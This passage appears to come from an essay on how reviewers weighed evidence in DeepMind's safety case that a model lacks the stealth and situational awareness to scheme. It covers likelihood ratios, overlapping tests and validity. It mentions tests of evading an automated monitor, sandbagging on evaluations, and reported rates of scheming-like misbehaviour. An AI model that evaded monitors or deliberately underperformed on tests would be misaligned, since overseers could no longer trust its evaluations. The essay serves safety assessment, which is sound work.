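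They followed *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that asks reviewers to search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and to assess the strength of the evidence with confirmation measures. In confirmation theory, evidence E supports a claim C if E is more probable when C is true than when C is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) mentions two measures of how much E supports C, named after Keynes and Eells:

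Keynes = ln [P(C | E) / P(C)], and Eells = P(C | E) − P(C).

Both compare the probability of the claim before and after the evidence, so both depend on the prior. The likelihood ratio doesn't. Suppose a failed test is four times as probable if the model lacks an ability as it is if the model has it:

| Prior probability that the model lacks the ability | Posterior probability | Eells | Keynes |
|---|---|---|---|
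| 10% | 31% | 0.21 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The test and its result are the same in every row. A developer who was already confident would report a tiny Eells value, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that the test was poor. The likelihood ratio is the most useful of the three measures for a regulator with a different prior.

Barrett and colleagues made this comparison of likelihoods for each claim but reported the results in words. Their five categories were strong, moderate and weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. Two members of the team did the weighing and reached these verdicts:

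| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real deployment | Weak | Weak |

Among the stealth tests, they gave the most weight to one on concealing earlier actions and one on getting past an automated monitor. A model with excellent stealth should have done much better on both. They gave less weight to a longer test, set in a customer support job, because a model could also fail it through bad planning. The other two measured things like persuasion as much as stealth.

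In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to realize that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They also pointed out that a model that understood its situation might still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly.

### Why they published no figures

The reviewers gave three reasons for not reporting numerical estimates. The likelihoods would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and more precise arithmetic would not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real deployment.

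They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers if time permits. Many of their eventual criticisms were already in the notes they made on first reading the safety case, so the weighing probably helped them explain their doubts more than it helped them find new ones.

### Combining tests that overlap

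Overlap is the easiest of the three problems to handle mathematically. Suppose a model fails two tests, and each failure has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of "lacks the ability". If the results are independent among models that lack the ability, and also among models that have it, the combined ratio is 5 × 5 = 25. If the second test repeats the first, the first result determines the second, so the combined ratio stays at 5.

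The general rule covers these two extremes and everything between them:

combined ratio = ratio for the first failure × [P(second failure | first failure, lacks ability) / P(second failure | first failure, has ability)].

The part in square brackets is the conditional likelihood ratio. It measures what the second result adds for someone who already knows the first.

For example, suppose models without the ability fail each test 90% of the time and models with it fail 18% of the time, which gives a ratio of 5. Suppose also that the second test repeats the first result in half of cases and is independent in the rest. After one failure, a model without the ability fails again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, and a model with it fails again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 59%. The ratio for the second failure, given the first, is 0.95/0.59, or about 1.6, so the ratio for both failures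 together is about 8.

| How often the second test repeats the first | Conditional ratio for the second test | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 25 |
| 10% of cases | 3.5 | 17 |
| 25% of cases | 2.4 | 12 |
| 50% of cases | 1.6 | 8 |
| Always | 1 | 5 |

A small overlap does a lot of damage. At 25%, the second test has already lost more than half of its value.

The error grows quickly with more tests. If each of the eleven awareness tests had a ratio of 2 and an analyst treated them all as independent, the combined ratio would be 2¹¹, or 2,048. If the eleven amount to only three distinct tests, the combined ratio is 2³, or 8. On the forensic scale, 2,048 is strong support and 8 is weak support.

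*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* handles overlap by giving a second piece of evidence more weight the more surprising or diverse it is relative to the first. This is a reasonable guide, but surprise alone isn't enough. If a result had a 10% chance of occurring whether or not the model has the ability, it is surprising, but its conditional ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to the evidence.

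Estimating the conditional ratio from data requires positive controls, meaning models known to be capable of scheming, so that an evaluator can count how often those that fail one test also fail the next. Nobody has a collection of such models, but reviewers can still ask whether two tests would fail for the same reason, as Barrett and colleagues did when they reduced eleven tests to three.

### When the dispute is about validity

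The third reason for withholding figures is the strongest. Suppose that if the tests are valid, a model without the ability always fails them and a model with it fails 2% of the time, so the ratio of their failure rates is 50. If the tests are invalid, perhaps because they are too hard or too narrow, both kinds of model always fail. With a 50% chance that the tests are valid, a model with the ability fails 51% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 2. As with sandbagging, more test runs would hardly raise the ratio, but a 90% chance of validity would raise it to about 8.5.

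One way to check validity is to give the model an easier version of the same test. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions an easier version of one awareness test, in which the instructions tell the model which file to edit, but doesn't give the results. If a model passes the easier version but fails the normal one, it can evidently edit the file, so its failure is better evidence that it didn't notice the restriction.

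The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's theory that a model needs both abilities. They argued that either might be enough, because the software and information around the model could make up for what it lacks. This matters more than the test scores. Suppose that after seeing the results, a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20% chance that it has enough situational awareness:

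| | The two abilities are independent | A model with one has a 90% chance of having the other |
|---|---|---|
| Harm requires both abilities | 4% | 18% |
| Either ability is enough | 36% | 22% |

Each cell gives the probability that the model has what it needs to cause severe harm. A regulator who acts when that probability exceeds 20%, as in the earlier illustration, would clear the model under DeepMind's theory but require safeguards under the reviewers' theory, however closely the two abilities are related.

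The reviewers' historical evidence against DeepMind's theory is only partly convincing. They cite two events that didn't involve stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. But Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the $1 billion at which the reviewers' definition of severe financial harm begins. Both events are good evidence against DeepMind's headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but because they were accidents, they are weaker evidence about deliberate scheming, which most of DeepMind's argument concerns.

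### How other safety-case methods use probability

Other methods also avoid putting a single probability on the final claim, but they treat the uncertainty in different ways.

In Assurance 2.0, reviewers weigh each piece of evidence, and if it is weighty enough, they proceed as if the claim it supports were true. The rest of the argument can then use ordinary logic. Each of these judgments is a small threshold decision, and the doubts that remain after each one can add up. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 95% certain, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. The method requires reviewers to record and assess residual doubts, but this helps only if someone considers them together.

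Another approach counts doubts instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which count how many of the identified doubts, called defeaters, the author has resolved. Barrett and colleagues listed 20 defeaters to DeepMind's argument, half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. If DeepMind resolved 15, the score would be 15 out of 20. The score is easy to check, but it has no defined relationship to confidence. The five remaining defeaters might be trivial, or one might be that the model deliberately failed the tests.

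Balesni and colleagues use their three factors mainly to organize the argument. They don't require numerical estimates, and think current methods would very likely produce miscalibrated ones. Separating the factors is still useful because it shows which one a new result bears on. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, for example, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor tried to provoke them. Those figures measure what the models tend to do, so they bear on the second factor and can't strengthen a weak inability argument. They also can't be inserted directly into the formula, because they are rates of misbehaviour per scenario and the formula uses the probability that a model will scheme at some point in its life.

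Lee and colleagues allow for statistical reasoning as well as deduction, analogy and other kinds of reasoning, and offer a template for accepting a risk when it falls below a threshold. They also describe comparative arguments, in which a developer shows that a system is no worse than the people or software already doing the job. DeepMind made this kind of comparison in its case between the model's stealth scores and human scores, but reported that the human results were few and noisy.

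Google now tracks stealth and situational awareness as a formal capability level. A model that reaches this level must undergo periodic risk assessments, but the level does not require a safety case. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### Words or ranges

One reason to withhold figures is that a reader might copy a ratio of 3 into a calculation and forget that two people had guessed it. Lund and Iyer object that a decision maker has no reason to adopt someone else's likelihood ratio, and this objection is strongest when no reference data exist to test the ratio. Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single figure, but the range could be too wide to help. If three successive conditional ratios each lie between 0.8 and 4, the combined ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 64.

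But the verbal categories rest on the same subjective judgements, and they hide more of the differences in strength between pieces of evidence. Suppose a regulator starts with a 40% probability that the model has the dangerous abilities and requires safeguards above 20%. To lift the safeguards, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.7, meaning the evidence is at least 2.7 times as likely if the model lacks the abilities as if it has them. Ratios of 2 and 4 could both reasonably count as "weak confirmation", but a ratio of 2 lowers the probability only to 25%, so the safeguards stay, while a ratio of 4 lowers it to 14%, so they can be lifted.

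Describing evidence in words can also create disagreements that numbers would remove. Barrett and colleagues call two of the stealth tests weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and weak evidence against it in another. If they had given a range of 0.8 to 1.2, readers would have seen that the tests hardly mattered either way.

On balance, reviewers should publish a range for each test, the probabilities behind it, and an explanation of how they allowed for overlap. They should state their views on validity separately, so that a regulator who trusts the tests more or less than they do can redo the calculation. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own judgements before discussing them. Publishing those first estimates would show how much the reviewers disagreed.

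Leaving out the figures probably did little harm in this case. The reviewers considered the decision highly critical. If a miss were a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator in the last example would need a ratio of about 67 to lift the safeguards. That is far more than anyone would describe as weak, so the verdict in words was enough to show that these tests could not justify lifting them.

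Any published range would also need an expiry date. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover only immediate successors within about four months. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covered a much stronger model, which shows much higher evaluation awareness, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. This makes sandbagging a greater concern, so a failure that favoured "lacks the ability" by a factor of 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro could favour it by considerably less for its successors.
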